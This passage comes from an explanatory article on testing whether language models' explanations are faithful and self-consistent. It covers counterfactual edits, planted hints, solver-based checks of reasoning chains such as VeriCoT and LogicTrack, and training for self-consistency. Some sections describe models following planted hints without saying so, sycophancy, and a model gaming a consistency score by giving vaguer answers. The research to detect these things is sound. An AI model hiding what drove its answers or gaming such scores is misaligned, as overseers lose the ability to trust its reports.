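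The study compared the reasoning in these pairs after removing phrases such as "the document says". On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.784 when the answer flipped and 0.817 when it stayed the same. Reasoning on unrelated questions scored 0.140. In one pair, the document called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled both times that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In one answer, it then allowed that there might be a politician with the same name, and in the other it rejected the document's claim.

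This evidence is suggestive but thin. No model contributed more than 13 flips, and the prompts gave different instructions, so a model could change its answer by following them. The similarity score mostly reflects subject matter, so two texts can score high even if they contradict each other. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed reliably along with its answer. In the five GPT-4o pairs that the study examined closely, the model cited specific facts when the document came after its own answer, and expressed uncertainty when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge.

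This is more a test of faithfulness than of coherence. If the same three facts about Seki come before both verdicts, those facts can't be what made the model choose one verdict over the other.

### Changing the factor that an explanation names

An explanation that names a decisive factor implies that the answer would change without it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this test. One of their cases concerns Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which had to explain a computer program containing this line:

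random number between 0 and 1 × max, rounded down, + min.

With max set to 10 and min to 2, the rounded part runs from 0 to 9, so the result runs from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. If so, changing the names should remove it. When the researchers' program renamed the variables "a" and "b", which leaves the calculation unchanged, the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. It returned with names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower".

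Another model wrote the explanation of Gemma's error. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads a target model's responses, picks out an odd one, and runs 5 to 15 such experiments to find the cause. Each investigation costs a dollar or two. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The investigator traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt. When it changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

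The test measures faithfulness, not whether the model's answer makes sense. The explanation about parameter names, for example, is a good account of why Gemma gave a false answer. But many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effect of each edit and don't treat the explanations as established.

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own answer by checking whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses the model's new answer. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the explanation. Many answers are easy to predict without help, so only the improvement between the two guesses counts in the explanation's favour. *Do LLM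 Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases, with both people and models as predictors.

Changing only the factors that an explanation names can miss the ones it leaves out. In the pupil example, the explanation names the Earth's tilt, but the tester has to change the pupil's opinion. Many researchers therefore plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model follows it without saying so. This lets the researcher know the hidden factor in advance, but success with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tells models that a simulator will use their reasoning to predict their answers to changed questions, and trains them to write reasoning that makes this possible. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method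 gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

Inspecting a model's internal activity has not replaced the experiment either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. They then let it consult three tools that describe this activity in words or labelled features, but none improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the factor and the behaviour, but their descriptions almost never included a causal link between the two.

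Researchers can apply a similar test to single steps of a chain of thought. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models restart from each step of a solution 50 times and counted how often they reached the original answer. One geometry solution has two steps that look almost the same, in which the model suspects a mistake and decides to check. One step had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer, while the other uncovered a sign error in a point's position and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Models that tried to pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score the measurements would allow.

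### Translating the steps into logic

A model can reach the right conclusion by steps that do not support it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 Turbo solves a logic puzzle correctly although its chain of reasoning fails to establish the answer. One way to check the steps is to translate them into formulas and give them to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true. If they can't, the steps contradict each other. A conclusion follows from its premises exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion can't all be true, so the solver can check that too.

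Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check a chain of thought in this way, one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. The solver checks whether the formula contradicts what the earlier steps established, or already follows from it.
3. If neither is the case, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense, and the solver checks whether the step follows once that premise is added.
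4. A judging model decides whether the added premise is acceptable.

A step can fail because it contradicts earlier steps, because the system finds no premise that supports it, or because the language model can't translate it.

In their worked example, a benefit is open to any child who is under 21 and lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, and the question is whether he qualified in 2023. One step of the reasoning is that Charlie was at most 18 that year:

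age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.

This does not follow from his year of birth until the system adds a premise about ages, which holds for every person x and year y:

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x).

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the denial "Charlie was over 18" would now require an age both above 18 and at most 18. The solver finds this contradiction, so the step follows. Charlie was therefore under 21 and gets the benefit under the rule.

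Feng and colleagues tested the system on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the translation. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Questions | Chains that passed (%) | Correct answers, all chains (%) | Correct answers, passed (%) | Correct answers, failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45 | 76 | 94 | 61 |
| Biomedicine | 25 | 81 | 84 | 80 |
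| Tax law | 15 | 80 | 87 | 79 |

The check is informative for the puzzles, which consist of short explicit rules. But in tax law, 85% of the chains failed it, and their answers were correct almost as often as the average. Some of those chains may have reached a correct answer by bad reasoning, which is what the system is meant to catch. Others probably failed because they left out something a human reader would have supplied. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which uses the same solver, reports that any small logical leap or unstated assumption makes its check fail.

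A newer system, *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), checks each step as the model writes it and has the model rewrite any step that scores too low. On a set of logic questions called FOLIO, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that failed the solver's check fell from 76% to 28%, while its accuracy slipped from 79% to 78%. The fall in failed steps partly results from the design, because the system discards steps that fail. Accuracy is a more independent measure, and the accuracy results were mixed across seven models and eight sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 54% to 80% on one set of puzzles and fell from 62% to 55% on another test.

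A solver checks whether an explanation is coherent and whether each step follows from the ones before. It doesn't measure faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects how the model produced its answer. The model's correct explanation of the Earth's tilt would pass even if the pupil's opinion had led to the answer.

### When the formula and the sentence differ

The main weakness of the method is that a formula may not mean what the sentence means, and a solver can't detect the difference. In Charlie's case, the premise about ages only sets an upper limit of 18. Feng and colleagues write that the solver would have reported a contradiction with this premise if the step had claimed that Charlie was at most 15. But a boy of 12 satisfies both limits, so the solver would find no contradiction and the system would look for a further premise. Any reader can see that someone born in 2005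 can't be 15 in 2023, but the solver would need an added premise that a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17.

Translation can create or hide a contradiction, as can rewriting claims to compare them in pairs. The study of moral advice created some contradictions by translating "depends on" as "if and only if".

Searching for missing premises adds a risk, because a false premise can make a bad step follow logically. In the tax questions, the judging model rejected about 16% of the common-sense premises that VeriCoT supplied. Anyone relying on a solver's result should therefore read the premises and formulas alongside the original sentences. This is often easier than judging the whole argument, because each premise is a short statement to accept or reject.

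### Training models to agree with themselves

Developers could use these tests during training as well as afterwards. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that the usual training methods score one answer at a time, so a model isn't penalized for contradicting itself in another conversation. They propose scoring related answers together.

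Let x₁ and x₂ be two related prompts, and y₁ and y₂ the model's answers to them. A consistency function φ returns 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. In one version of the proposal, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

L(θ) + λ · E[ φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) ],

where L is the ordinary training score, E is the average over the answers the model might give, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Take Gemini's answers about the river and the salt flat, and suppose it answered yes whenever it did not answer no. Two runs chosen at random would then give the same answer to both questions about 63% of the time, so the average of φ would be −0.63.

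The paper works through eight case studies. Five of them show the range:

| Case | What training compares | Consistent if |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The same question from users with different opinions | The answers mean the same |
| Facts | Two statements that contradict each other | The model's verdicts on them are opposite |
| Chain of thought | A prompt, and a copy that changes the factor the reasoning called decisive | The reasoning accounts for the model's answers to both |
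| Confidence | The model's stated chance of being right, and its results over many attempts | The two match |
| Scientific hypotheses | A rule the model states, and data such as planets' positions | The rule reproduces the data |

The other three case studies cover explanations of a model's internal mechanisms, attacks that a model devises against itself, and training on a model's own grades. These case studies are mainly proposals for what to reward, not new experiments, though other researchers have already trained models on some of the objectives.

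Good consistency rules are hard to write. The one for facts gives −1 to a model whose verdicts on two contradictory statements are not opposite, even if both verdicts are correct. The paper's example pairs "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" with "the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period". Pres and colleagues have in mind a model that has just learned the first statement as a fact and should therefore reject the second. But both statements are false, so a well-informed model would reject both and get −1. Contradictory statements can both be false but not both true, so the rule should penalise only a model that accepts both.

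A model can also satisfy φ by being consistently wrong. If Gemini had placed the river south of the salt flat in every answer to both questions, it would have scored a perfect 0. Pres and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary score L, which rewards correct answers, in the objective. This helps only where the training data include the right answer. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for the purpose.

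A model can also avoid contradictions by saying less. Pres and colleagues warn that a model may become so cautious that it never contradicts itself but is useless. Something similar happened in the opposite-question test, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fewer pairs flagged with a short thinking budget (0.04%) than with a long one (0.25%). But with the short budget, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer on 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the long one. Declining to answer is right when a model doesn't know a film's release date, but a training score based only on contradictions would reward declining just as much when the model does know. Pres and colleagues suggest also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour.

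Pres and colleagues also argue that the approach is practical because models can judge whether two answers agree more easily than they can write consistent ones. That may be true of two short answers to opposite questions, but it is doubtful for longer or less direct conflicts, because GPT-4o recognised only 39% of the inconsistent sets among its own answers. Training with a judge that misses this many would leave most contradictions unpenalised.

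Developers who want faithful explanations can also choose whether to change the explanations or the behaviour they describe. If a model's answers follow the user's opinion and its explanations don't mention this, developers could train it to admit the influence or to resist it. Both would satisfy a rule that compares explanations with behaviour, but only resisting the influence would make the answers more reliable.

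Early attempts to train models to predict their own behaviour have worked better than attempts to train them to explain it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to say whether a given change to a prompt would alter their response. The models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which the training had not included. Training models to describe the causes of their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results.
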